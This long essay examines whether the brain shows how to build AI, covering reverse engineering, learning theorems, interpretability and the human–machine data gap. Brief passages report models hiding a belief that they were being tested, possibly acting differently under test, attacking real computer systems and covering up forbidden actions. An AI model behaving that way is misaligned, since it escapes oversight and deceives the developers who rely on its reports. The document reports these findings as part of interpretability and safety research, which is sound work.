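None of this led to the explanation that electrical engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next. Yet the wiring diagram was enough to copy the chip in a simulation that runs the games, because every transistor follows the same known rule. The brain, by contrast, has hundreds of types of neuron, and the rules they follow are mostly unknown.

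Jonas and Kording acknowledge limits to the comparison. The brain evolved, while a small team designed the chip, and brain areas may be more specialised. They also recorded the chip only while it was starting up the games. Removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as adding two numbers. Someone who already suspected that it contained an adding circuit could also have looked for one. They conclude that if the brain is simple, people may eventually guess how it works and confirm the guess by experiment, but if it isn't, this approach may never succeed.

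### Working backwards from behaviour

Cognitive scientists often try to explain the mind from behaviour, without looking inside the brain. *How Hard Is Cognitive Science?* (Rich, de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij, 2021) treats this as a mathematical problem. A scientist has an error-free list of what somebody did in various situations and must find a process that could plausibly have produced that behaviour. The paper proves that several versions of the problem are intractable and that some are uncomputable, which means that no program can solve every case, however long it runs.

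The problem is hard because of the requirement that "plausibly" adds. A long table listing each observed situation with its response would reproduce the data perfectly, but it would explain nothing and could not predict the response to a new situation. The scientist needs something more compact that a mind could use. The number of compact processes grows exponentially with their permitted size, and the theorem implies that no shortcut for searching them works for every possible set of observations.

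Like other results of this type, this one assumes that P and NP differ, and it is about the worst case. A method that could always recover a process from its behaviour would have to work even on encryption programs, which can be short but are designed so that nobody can work out the key from the output. The brain was under no evolutionary pressure to be hard to decipher, so it may be a much easier case, but nobody has shown that it is.

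The scientist in the theorem also has to work from a given list of observations, and cannot choose which ones to make. Results about very simple machines, which have a fixed number of internal states and move between them as inputs arrive, show how much this can matter. In 1978 Mark Gold proved that finding the smallest such machine that fits a given list of observations is intractable in general. In 1987 Dana Angluin showed that the task becomes easy if the investigator can choose the inputs and is given a counterexample whenever a guess is wrong.

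Rich and her co-authors' theorem refutes the idea that enough good data about behaviour will always lead to an explanation in a reasonable time. It doesn't show that reverse engineering must fail, because researchers can choose what to show a person and can also look inside the brain. Van Rooij later helped extend this kind of argument to engineers who train machines on human behaviour, in the 2024 paper that borrowed Fodor's line about flying pigs.

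### Explaining how the brain learns

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks most of this difficulty is avoidable. Explaining all the knowledge an adult brain has learned over decades would be hopeless, but an engineer building a similar mind would need only the rules by which the brain learns, and could let the machine acquire the knowledge. In his essay series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Byrnes estimates that about 96 per cent of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, learns from scratch. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, supplies drives and innate reactions.

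The genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one. It has about three billion letters, each carrying up to two bits, or 750 megabytes in total. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, and storing even one bit about each would take some 17,000 times as much space. Genes must therefore provide rules for growing a brain and for changing it through experience.

However, rules for growth can build a great deal into a brain before it learns anything. Mineault notes that brain wiring varies little between flies and drives their behaviour directly, while learning plays a much larger part in the mammalian cortex. A fly's connectome is therefore a poor test of Byrnes's proposal. The main disagreement is over how much useful structure evolution has put into the human cortex. If there is a lot, an engineer who copied only the learning rules would get a machine that learned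 far more slowly than a child. And 750 megabytes is an upper limit on the length of the instructions, which could be far shorter and still be very hard to discover.

In *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (2020), Dileep George and colleagues start from a different theorem, the *no free lunch theorem*. Under this theorem, no learning method predicts better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose seven coin tosses all land heads. Only two sequences of eight tosses begin this way, one ending in heads and the other in tails, so there is no reason to predict either until you assume something about the coin. A learner that does well must therefore have assumptions that suit its world.

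People learn quickly about a wide range of things, so George and colleagues take the brain as proof that a workable set of assumptions exists. They don't expect brain data alone to reveal these assumptions, so they look for ideas that fit the neuroscience, match some regularity in the world and make a program learn faster. The last two requirements are checks that Brooks's travellers didn't have.

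Their example is a vision program for reading CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. Like the visual cortex, it handles outlines separately from surfaces, and links between neighbouring units keep each outline continuous. On a standard test of reading text in photographs, it beat deep neural networks while using about 300 times less training data. So the assumptions they borrowed from the brain worked well for letters. But more conventional networks with much more data have since learned to read distorted text too, and to recognize almost everything else in a picture.

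### What AI has taken from neuroscience

The best-known case for borrowing from the brain is *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Demis Hassabis, Dharshan Kumaran, Christopher Summerfield and Matthew Botvinick. They argue that the brain can suggest new algorithms and support existing ones. If biologists find that the brain uses something like a known algorithm, they say, that algorithm is more likely to be a useful part of a general intelligence. They don't think engineers should copy biology for its own sake.

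Artificial neural networks are the most important idea AI has borrowed from the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as simple logical devices, and networks of adjustable units followed in the 1950s. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to an edge in one small part of the scene. *Convolutional networks*, which are used for image recognition, borrow this arrangement, so each unit takes input from a small patch of the picture. If 10,000 units each took input from all 10,000 dots of a small picture, they would need 100 million weights. If each takes input from a patch of three by three dots and they all share the same weights, they need nine. No brain can share weights like this, since every neuron has its own synapses, so engineers kept the idea that the same feature can appear anywhere but implemented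 it with far fewer weights.

Ideas have also passed from computer science to neuroscience. Reinforcement learning grew partly out of research on how animals learn from rewards, but computer scientists then developed a precise method in which a program learns from the difference between the reward it predicted and the reward it received. In the 1990s neuroscientists used this mathematics to work out that cells releasing dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, signal a very similar difference.

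It can be hard to tell whether an AI method was copied from the brain. Hassabis and his co-authors give *experience replay* as an example of one that was. DeepMind's game-playing programs stored past moments of play and replayed them, much as the sleeping brain replays the day's memories. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had used experience replay by 1992, two years before a well-known study reported this kind of replay in sleeping rats.

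Researchers are now trying to copy whole wiring diagrams into artificial neural networks. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a network that controls a virtual fly and is laid out like the fly's connectome. After training, it moved the body more accurately than the networks it was compared with, and it learned faster. The comparison tests whether the connectome is a good starting point for training. It only has to be that, because the network, unlike an emulation, doesn't have to work as a fly does.

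Much of what makes today's systems work did not come from the brain. Nearly all of them learn by *backpropagation*, which uses calculus to work backwards through a network and find how a small change to each weight would affect the error. Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, objected in 1989 that real neurons were unlikely to do this, and neuroscientists still don't know how the brain works out which connections to change. Some promising ideas taken from the brain also aren't widely used. Hassabis and his co-authors described a method, modelled on how synapses stabilise, that protects a network's old skills while it learns new ones, but most developers still train a model and then leave its weights fixed.

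In June 2017, a month before Hassabis and his co-authors published their paper, researchers at Google introduced the *transformer*, the type of network behind nearly all of today's language models. Its central operation is called attention, which was also on the paper's list of ideas from the brain. The transformer's inventors were working on machine translation, and one of the main advantages they reported was that it could process all the words of a sentence at once, which made it much faster to train on the chips they had.

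## Training a system that nobody designed in detail

Nine years before Google's researchers introduced the transformer, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, criticised people who hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence. He listed five proposals of this kind:

1. Calculate how many operations the brain performs each second, buy a supercomputer that can do as many, and run the best available neural networks on it.
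2. Wait for intelligence to emerge from the internet as it grows more complex.
3. Program a very large number of common-sense facts into a computer and let it reason about them.
4. Scan the human brain and duplicate it part by part.
5. Collect a huge amount of computing power and evolve an AI, as natural selection evolved people.

Supporters of these ideas often cited the brain as the only example of intelligence and natural selection as the only method known to produce it. Yudkowsky replied that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you understand about flight is that "somehow birds magically fly".

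He accepted that copying the brain and simulating evolution would both work eventually, although evolving an AI might take a computer the size of the Moon and a quintillion simulated planets. But he warned that people who built an AI without knowing how it worked could not predict "any kind of positive outcome from it" and could not rule out that it would kill orphans.

Some readers doubted that understanding would come first. Will Pearson replied that nothing guarantees that every problem is open to insight, and that AI might involve a lot of "parameter tweaking that we don't understand". Robin Hanson wrote that some systems may be just "a mass of details".

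The AI systems of 2026 most resemble the first proposal, since they are neural networks running on enormous computers. But that proposal leaves out training, which gives the systems their abilities. Pearson's phrase describes training quite well, except that a program does the tweaking.

### How training finds the weights

Suppose a program has to work out a taxi firm's prices from two receipts, £5 for a 1-kilometre trip and £9 for a 3-kilometre trip. It predicts each fare as a fixed charge *b* plus a charge *a* for each kilometre. The numbers *a* and *b* are its weights, and both start at zero.

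The loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are, can be the average squared error:

L = ½ × [(a + b − 5)² + (3a + b − 9)²]

Next, the program calculates the *gradient*, which is the list of slopes showing how quickly the loss changes as each weight increases. At the start the slope is −32 for a and −14 for b. Both are negative, so raising either weight would reduce the loss, and raising a would reduce it faster. The program then changes every weight at once by a small multiple of its slope, in the direction that reduces the loss:

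new weight = old weight − 0.1 × slope

It recalculates the slopes and repeats.

| Steps taken | Charge per kilometre (a) | Fixed charge (b) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0.00 | £0.00 | 53 |
| 1 | £3.20 | £1.40 | 2.08 |
| 2 | £2.64 | £1.24 | 0.64 |
| 100 | £2.02 | £2.94 | 0.0006 |

The firm charges £3 plus £2 a kilometre. Nobody gave the program these prices, and it never had to try every possible pair.

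A language model learns in much the same way, but has billions or trillions of weights. If it gives a probability p to the correct next piece of text, its loss on that piece is −ln p. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 1 per cent. A change that raises this to 2 per cent lowers the loss from 4.6 to 3.9, even if the model still gives a wrong answer a higher probability. Training can therefore reward partial progress.

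Blind search would be hopeless because even a network with only a thousand weights, each limited to ten values, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. Training tries one setting at a time and uses the slopes, which measure how the error changes with each weight, to choose the next. Backpropagation calculates all the slopes together, using about twice the computation needed to make the prediction. Without it, each weight would have to be changed separately and the network run again every time.

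Following the gradient also improves a network much faster than random mutation would. In a network with N weights, a small random change typically achieves only about 1/√N of the improvement that an equally large step along the gradient would, and half of all random changes make the network worse. With a trillion weights, that fraction is a millionth. Evolution can do better than mutation alone by combining the genes of two parents. Jeff, a reader of the 2008 essay, pointed out that this makes evolution faster in proportion to the square root of the genome's length.

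A program that follows the gradient could get stuck at a setting that is better than nearby settings but far from the best. This usually doesn't happen with large networks, but researchers still don't have a full theory of why.

Training can also supply the information a working system needs. Storing a trillion weights at 16 bits each takes 16 trillion bits. A designer who chose one bit every second would need about half a million years to specify them. Training sets the weights using examples, so the designer only has to specify the procedure.

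### What the builders have and what they lack

The developers of a language model have the recipe for making it: the *architecture* (the arrangement of its units and connections), the training data, the loss and the training program. They also have the finished weights, so they can copy the model exactly and record every unit at every moment. Nobody has such a recipe for a human brain, or can copy or record one this completely.

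The people who train a language model can't explain how its weights produce its behaviour. In the taxi program, each weight's role is obvious because a person chose the formula. Nobody chose what each weight in a language model does, because training adjusted the weights automatically to reduce the loss.

In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) describe such systems as "grown". The essay is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. They contrast language models, whose developers have a recipe for training them but no design, with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Programmers wrote Deep Blue by hand, so they can look at any part of its code and see what it does and how it fits with the rest.

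A programmer who finds a mistake in Deep Blue can correct the relevant line, but the developers of a language model usually have to train it further and then test whether the problem has gone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the only way to find a *jailbreak*, a trick that gets past a model's restrictions, is by trial. He adds that AI is missing from many high-stakes settings because developers can't fully set limits on its behaviour.

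In 2008 Yudkowsky accepted that two methods would eventually produce AI without an understanding of intelligence. By 2025 he and Soares were writing in *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, another page of the supplement, that people had already got "really quite far without needing to understand intelligence". They reject the idea that producing intelligence requires understanding it, because evolution produced it without any understanding of it.

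Yudkowsky and Soares think people could understand intelligence. The same human brain that learned to chip stone axes later invented nuclear reactors, which suggests that intelligence follows some general pattern. But a general pattern doesn't make every intelligent system easy to explain. They compare a language model to a burning log. Chemists know what fire is, but nobody can say which splinter will become the first ember to float away. They think ChatGPT could remain hard to understand even after decades of study.

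### A theorem about learning human behaviour

Van Rooij and colleagues claim that the search for a human-like program is intractable, based on a theorem about learning from examples. They imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She draws examples from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s, described by a string of n binary digits, with something a person might do in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the subset that would be human-like in situation s.

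The problem they call *AI-by-Learning* is then as follows. Given a size limit K and a way of sampling from D, find a program A, no longer than K, that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a situation drawn from D. The fraction on the right is the probability that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like. Both δ(n) and ε(n) can be very small, as long as they eventually stay above 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

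This is a very low standard. Suppose 256 of 1,024 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, so picking at random succeeds 25 per cent of the time. If n is 100 and both margins are 1/n², the program needs to succeed only 25.01 per cent of the time, and the method needs to produce such a program only once in 10,000 attempts.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue by contradiction, starting from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance that Shuichi Hirahara had proved intractable in 2022. You receive examples that each consist of a string of digits and a label, 0 or 1. You also have a promise that one of two things is true:

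- some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly;
- no short program predicts the labels better than guessing, except by a negligible margin.

Your task is to say which.

Somebody with a fast method for AI-by-Learning could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run the method many times, and test each program it produces on fresh examples. At least one of the programs should do noticeably better than guessing if a perfect program exists, and none will if no short program can beat guessing. Telling the two cases apart is quick. With 100,000 fresh examples, for instance, a program that is right 51 per cent of the time would look like a guesser less than once in a thousand tests. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

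The argument assumes that fast programs can't solve every problem in NP even if they make random choices. This is slightly stronger than assuming that P and NP differ, and it is also unproved.

Van Rooij and colleagues say that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human-like but will be wrong in exponentially many situations. If you think your AI is very human-like, they write, you haven't tested it critically enough. They also argue that building a mind in pieces wouldn't help, because a fast way of learning the pieces and joining them together would also be a fast way of learning the whole.

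### One distribution or all of them

The main objection is that human behaviour is a particular distribution, while the proof needs a method that works on any distribution a computer can efficiently sample. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the distribution D stands for human situations and behaviours in the informal description, but for whatever examples the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies in the proof. A method could learn human behaviour quickly and still fail on those examples, in which case there would be no contradiction.

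Guerzhoy shows that the argument is flawed by applying it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct label for a photograph", so the argument would imply that learning to label these photographs is intractable. But AlexNet learned to do it in 2012. The argument would even apply to learning whether a picture's average brightness is above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is easy.

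People can make a similar mistake about the problem of setting on-off switches to satisfy a list of conditions. The problem is hard in general, but there is a fast method if each condition involves only two switches. So anyone trying to show that a particular list is hard has to use facts about that list.

Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learning method could use. For example, chess players make legal moves, and people rarely write random strings of letters. Photographs have structure too, and convolutional networks learn from them easily because the networks' architecture suits that structure. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved it impossible to find an equally suitable method for learning human behaviour.

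Children learn to behave like the people around them within a few years and from a limited number of examples, which suggests that at least one such method exists. They may need a lot of evolved structure to do this, but the theorem, as van Rooij and colleagues interpret it, covers any learning method, including one with the right structure built in.

Guerzhoy also considers a possible repair to the proof. People can follow complicated procedures with pen and paper, including ciphers, and no practical learner could predict the encrypted outputs from data that contained only inputs and outputs. Guerzhoy replies that leaving out the person's working makes the problem artificially hard, and that including it, or a program for the cipher, might make the problem easy. A repaired proof would have to show that some natural and interesting part of human behaviour is unlearnable.

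Van Rooij and colleagues limit the distributions to those that a computer can sample efficiently, and they treat this limit as significant. Guerzhoy answers that this limit still allows many distributions that look nothing like human behaviour. He seems to be right, and without a further premise about people, the theorem doesn't support the conclusion about AGI.

Van Rooij and Guest also make an argument that doesn't depend on the theorem. Radboud University quotes a comparison with tide tables, which predicted high and low water long before anyone knew what caused the tides. Similarly, an AI model might predict what people do without explaining how they think. On this argument, a recipe can work, but it doesn't amount to a design.

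### The theorem and the language models that exist

Predicting human text is a limited version of AI-by-Learning, in which the situation is the text so far and the behaviour is what the writer wrote next. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss suggests that one of its models typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of nearly 50 per cent. A language model chooses among roughly 100,000 pieces, so a random guess would be right about 0.001 per cent of the time.

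This doesn't refute the theorem, which describes how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so no result at one level of complexity can contradict it. But for the same reason, the theorem can't show that a particular system will fail at a particular level, though van Rooij and colleagues use it that way when they call existing systems decoys. On text at least, trained models perform far above the "slightly better than chance" that the theorem was supposed to rule out.

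Predicting text well falls far short of having a human-like mind. Van Rooij and her co-authors are right that a system can look human in casual tests and then make errors that no person would. But this counts against AGI only if AGI has to think like a person as well as perform the same tasks. Also, not all training imitates people. DeepSeek's R1 learned partly from a program that checked its answers to mathematics problems, and a theorem about copying human behaviour doesn't directly apply to that training.

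### Looking for the missing account

Anthropic introduced its research on the *Transformer Circuits Thread* by saying of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". The field of *mechanistic interpretability* tries to find out. It originally aimed to reverse-engineer trained networks, as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable code. Complete success would give people a design for a system they had already trained without one.

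So far researchers have fully understood only extremely small trained networks, at least by a strict standard. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes models that the Alignment Research Center trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list, which a beginner could program in a few lines. The largest model the researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. Despite substantial effort, they failed to fully understand another that has 432 weights and reads lists of ten numbers.

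Their definition of full understanding is demanding because an explanation has to predict a model's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without trying the model on examples. Someone who knew only that the model chooses among ten positions might estimate its accuracy at 10 per cent. If the true figure is much higher, most of the model's success is still a surprise. Hilton measures this surprise in bits and compares it with the bits of selection used to choose the weights. If training had in effect picked one model out of 2¹⁰⁰, a full explanation could leave no more than 100 bits of surprise.

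Less demanding methods can produce false explanations. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found that standard statistics identified brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that many interpretability methods can similarly give plausible explanations of untrained networks, whose weights are still random. Researchers therefore have to test an explanation against alternatives, much as the fly researchers compared real wiring with scrambled wiring.

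Other results are more encouraging. Researchers have long worried about neurons that seem to respond to several unrelated things. A famous one in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that many apparently unrelated responses developed from one another. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself". He argues that the usual theory, that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neurons when they run out of space, is mostly wrong.

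In a preliminary study of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and colleagues at the company Goodfire estimate that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. They don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes a related Goodfire result, in which removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activity in one type of model raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent. The writer notes that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether these methods work on models with secret architectures.

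If Cammarata is right, researchers may soon have a good list of a network's parts. They would still have to explain how the parts work together, which is the problem Jonas and Kording had with their fully mapped chip. Cammarata also studies the connections between neurons and feels that one image model is now mostly understandable, but presents the general claim as a working hypothesis.

Two of the largest research groups have moved away from seeking a complete account of how models work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could solve more directly. Anthropic's team had been trying to break models down into understandable components and describe how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that a complete account has proven difficult, and that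 the team now focuses on safety research that could be useful within about six to eighteen months.

One of its more successful tools translates a model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers, into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe such a list and another to reconstruct the list from the description. Both copies get a reward when the reconstruction is accurate, so the description has to preserve useful information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so.

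The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so researchers have to check them by other means. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A description can show that a model suspects it is being tested without explaining how that suspicion arose or how it will affect the model's behaviour.

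### What training closed and what it left

Training let researchers build machines with many abilities they knew were possible, without needing to know how people do the same things. They needed a network that could represent the ability, a way of scoring partial success, and enough data and computation. Yudkowsky was right in 2008 that this could happen in principle, but he put much more hope in understanding than in anything resembling today's training.

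His warning about unpredictable results has held up better, though it was too sweeping. Developers can test a model and expect it to behave similarly in similar situations, just as bakers could rely on yeast before they knew what it was. Developers could also reasonably predict from earlier models that many people would find the resulting systems useful, as they do.

Tests alone reveal little about rare failures. If a model makes no dangerous mistakes in 10,000 randomly chosen tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a service that handled a billion requests a day would fail about 300,000 times a day. Even this calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer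 systems and tried to cover up actions that their developers had forbidden.

A design would let engineers predict some of these failures and correct their causes. It might also show whether a training method could produce the abilities machines still lack. With only a recipe, developers can extrapolate from earlier models, but they have to train the next one to find out whether it can do something new.

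## The brain as evidence that better methods remain to be found

Machines have acquired many human abilities through training, but they needed far more data than people do. Since 2025, this difference has led to a new version of the argument from the brain. The brain was originally cited as evidence that a machine could be intelligent at all, and is now cited as evidence that there is a much better way to train machines. People learn from little data with a brain that runs on about 20 watts, so some method with those properties must exist.

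The energy figure is weaker evidence about methods than the data figure. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 3,200 kilowatt-hours in eighteen years, a little more than the electricity a typical British home uses in a year. But some of that efficiency comes from what neurons are made of, and a program that learned exactly as the brain does would still use as much energy per operation as its chips required. By contrast, a method that can learn a language from 200 million words needs no more than that on any machine. The debate is therefore mostly about *sample efficiency*, how much a learner achieves from a given amount of data or experience.

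### The size of the data gap

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million by adulthood. Training text is measured in tokens, which are usually a little shorter than a word. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (Samuel Knoche, 2026) lists 14.8 trillion tokens for the open model DeepSeek-V3 and 36 trillion for another, Qwen 3. Qwen 3 therefore learned from roughly 180,000 times as much text as a person takes in by adulthood. Patel thinks the leading models use up to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which would make the ratio about a million to one.

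These ratios compare amounts of data that produce different results. A language model can recall more facts and use more languages than any person, and Knoche notes that by 2022 models already predicted the next word better than people. A fifteen-year-old knows far less but makes fewer absurd mistakes about what they do know. Nobody has measured how much text a model would need to match a fifteen-year-old in both breadth and reliability of knowledge.

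### Skills too new for evolution

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI, discussed the gap with Patel in a November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and contrasted that student with one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career.

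Sutskever accepted that evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so easily, since their ancestors needed those skills for hundreds of millions of years. But he argued that if people also quickly and reliably learn skills their ancestors didn't need, such as algebra and programming, they may simply have "better machine learning, period". He called human learning "a proof that it can be done" and said he had opinions about the principle behind it but couldn't discuss them freely. The Decoder (2025) reported his later clarification that larger models would keep improving but "something important" would still be missing.

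A new skill can depend on much older ones. Knoche describes a 2018 experiment in which Rachit Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game, so that players could no longer recognise things like ladders and monsters. The time people took to finish rose from under two minutes to over twenty. Video games are as new as programming, but players were relying on assumptions about objects that they already had. Mathematics may be similar. It draws on language and a sense of space, and people have spent centuries adapting its notation and textbooks to human learners. Sutskever's argument holds only if this kind of help is too small to explain how quickly people learn mathematics.

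### What the genome can pass on

A stronger form of the evolutionary reply is that evolution did the brain's pretraining, so a fair comparison should count hundreds of millions of years of selection as training data. But the genome holds at most 750 megabytes, which limits how much of that experience a child can inherit. (Patel gives 3 gigabytes because he counts a whole byte for each DNA letter.) Patel estimates that today's leading models have about 5 trillion weights. At 16 bits each, those would fill 10 terabytes, more than 13,000 times the genome's capacity, so a child can't inherit anything like a trained model's weights.

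A child could still inherit a very good way of learning, because a short rule can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. Suppose the task is to add any two numbers from 0 to 999. There are a million possible pairs, and a learner who treats them as unrelated has to see every one. A learner who assumes that addition works column by column, with the same rule in each column, has only 200 cases to learn, one for each pair of digits with and without a carried 1. That assumption takes one sentence to state and doesn't include any of the answers.

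Patel thinks evolution supplied things like good settings for learning and good goals to learn from. Curiosity is a plausible example. Knoche points to Agent57, a program that received extra rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations and beat the standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari benchmark.

The genome calculation is therefore evidence against the idea that people inherit large amounts of knowledge, but they could still inherit a learning rule. If that rule explains the gap, evolution's contribution doesn't undermine Sutskever's argument, because the rule is the better method he has in mind.

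### Sight and size

Children also take in much more than words. Knoche estimates that a child's eyes send the brain about 300 terabytes of information by the age of twelve, about fifteen times as much as the largest open text collections contain. Patel and Steven Byrnes both reply that people born blind are just as intelligent as anyone else. Byrnes thinks vision makes up more than 99 per cent of sensory data, though he hasn't checked the figure. If he is right, a child born blind receives, by twelve, at most about a seventh as much information as those text collections contain.

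Brains are also larger than today's models, if one synapse counts as one weight, and larger networks need less data. In 2022 DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study fitted a formula for a language model's loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no model can avoid. A, B, α and β are constants, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28. Making the network bigger shrinks only the middle term. If developers have split their computation optimally between size and data, the middle term is β/α, or about 0.82, times the last term. An infinitely large network could then reach the same loss with (1 + β/α)^(1/β), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that people must be on a different curve.

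Greater size could help real models more than that. Patel and Han note that developers train leading models on up to 100 times as much data as the formula recommends for their size, because small models are cheaper to run. For such a model, the same calculation gives a saving of about 140-fold, which would still leave a gap of over a thousandfold between Qwen 3 and a person.

The formula describes present training methods, and a different method might make better use of a very large network. Gwern (2024) speculates in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that very large networks might generalise as people do if developers trained them with unusually large adjustments and strong safeguards against memorising. If so, the missing method could be a fairly small change to the present one.

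### Byrnes's simple core

Byrnes made the most detailed case for an undiscovered method in June 2025, in *Foom & Doom 1*. It has four main premises:

1. People can do things that no existing AI can, such as founding a company and building it up to a billion dollars a year without outside help. Some algorithm can therefore do them.
2. The algorithm is fairly simple. The human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units that run more or less one learning algorithm. The genome is small, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees.
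3. The algorithm is general. A single brain design, without modification, was enough to invent farming, computers and rockets, which had no direct connection to life on the African savannah.
4. Language models don't have this algorithm, and no amount of further training or engineering will give it to them.

Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found. He expects it to lead to a new kind of AI that can work out for itself how to do an unfamiliar job, as a person can.

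The comparison with chimpanzees supports Byrnes less than it seems to. A chimpanzee's cortex has much the same repeating structure as ours but fewer than half as many neurons. If chimpanzees also have the core, the core isn't enough to do science, and the difference must come from something else, such as size or language. That would be closer to the view of the researchers Byrnes disagrees with, who expect a lot from making networks bigger.

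Byrnes states the fourth premise without defending it in the essay, but he does explain what he thinks language models lack. He writes that their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text, so existing human knowledge is a natural ceiling for them. People aren't limited to imitation. For example, deaf children in Nicaragua, who had grown up without a grammatical language, created one. But the mathematical proofs of 2026 went beyond existing human knowledge, so the ceiling doesn't apply to every subject. It may still apply where no program can check the answers.

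Byrnes considered the objection that somebody would already have found such a powerful method. He replied that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite a million-dollar prize. A mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI, Claude, proved it in November 2026, 167 years after Bernhard Riemann stated the problem. This supports Byrnes's point that a solution can exist for a very long time before anyone finds it. But Claude's part in the work counts against his prediction that language models would remain research aids, comparable to a search engine, and never become researchers in their own right.

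### Simple, soon and cheap to run

Even if the brain shows that a better method exists, we would need further premises to conclude that the method is simple, that people will find it soon, or that it will run well on current chips.

The genome could hold about as much text as a thousand novels, so the brain's design could be very complicated. Byrnes's argument that it is simple therefore depends on his premise about the cortex, which many neuroscientists would dispute.

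We also can't tell from the gap when anyone will find the method. Knoche contrasts Byrnes with Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who also thinks that current methods lack something fundamental. Byrnes worries that one discovery could lead to superintelligence within two years, while Bouchard thinks AGI isn't near because nobody knows how to close the gap. Byrnes himself points out that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out the cortex's algorithm. He guessed that AGI was "probably 5–25 years" away.

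Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch. Whether it would be depends on how much computation a brain does. Cotra estimated that a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while growing up. A card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would take over 300 years to do that many. If Moravec's estimate of 10¹³ operations a second for the brain is right, the total is a hundred times smaller and the card would need about three years. Memory is another problem, since storing one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would fill about 3,000 cards with 32 gigabytes each. Byrnes must therefore assume that a machine can leave out most of what synapses and neurons do. Sutskever raised the opposite possibility, that neurons do more computation than people think, which would make human-like learning harder to reproduce.

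### Buying sample efficiency with computation

Knoche thinks that a few familiar factors explain most of the gap, including prior experience, brain size and the ability to practise in imagination. He expects developers to close much of the gap by adding such things to present methods, but to need more computation to do so. In his view, training an AGI will take at least a thousand times more computation than the best gaming card can provide.

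Developers had little reason to use data efficiently while fresh text was plentiful, and recent attempts suggest there was room for improvement. In a contest called NanoGPT Slowrun, people train a language model on a limited amount of text with as much computation as they like. Gwern's *March 2026 News* reported that contestants had made training 5.5 times as data-efficient, partly by going over the same text repeatedly and combining several networks. Closing a 180,000-fold gap would take about seven such gains multiplied together.

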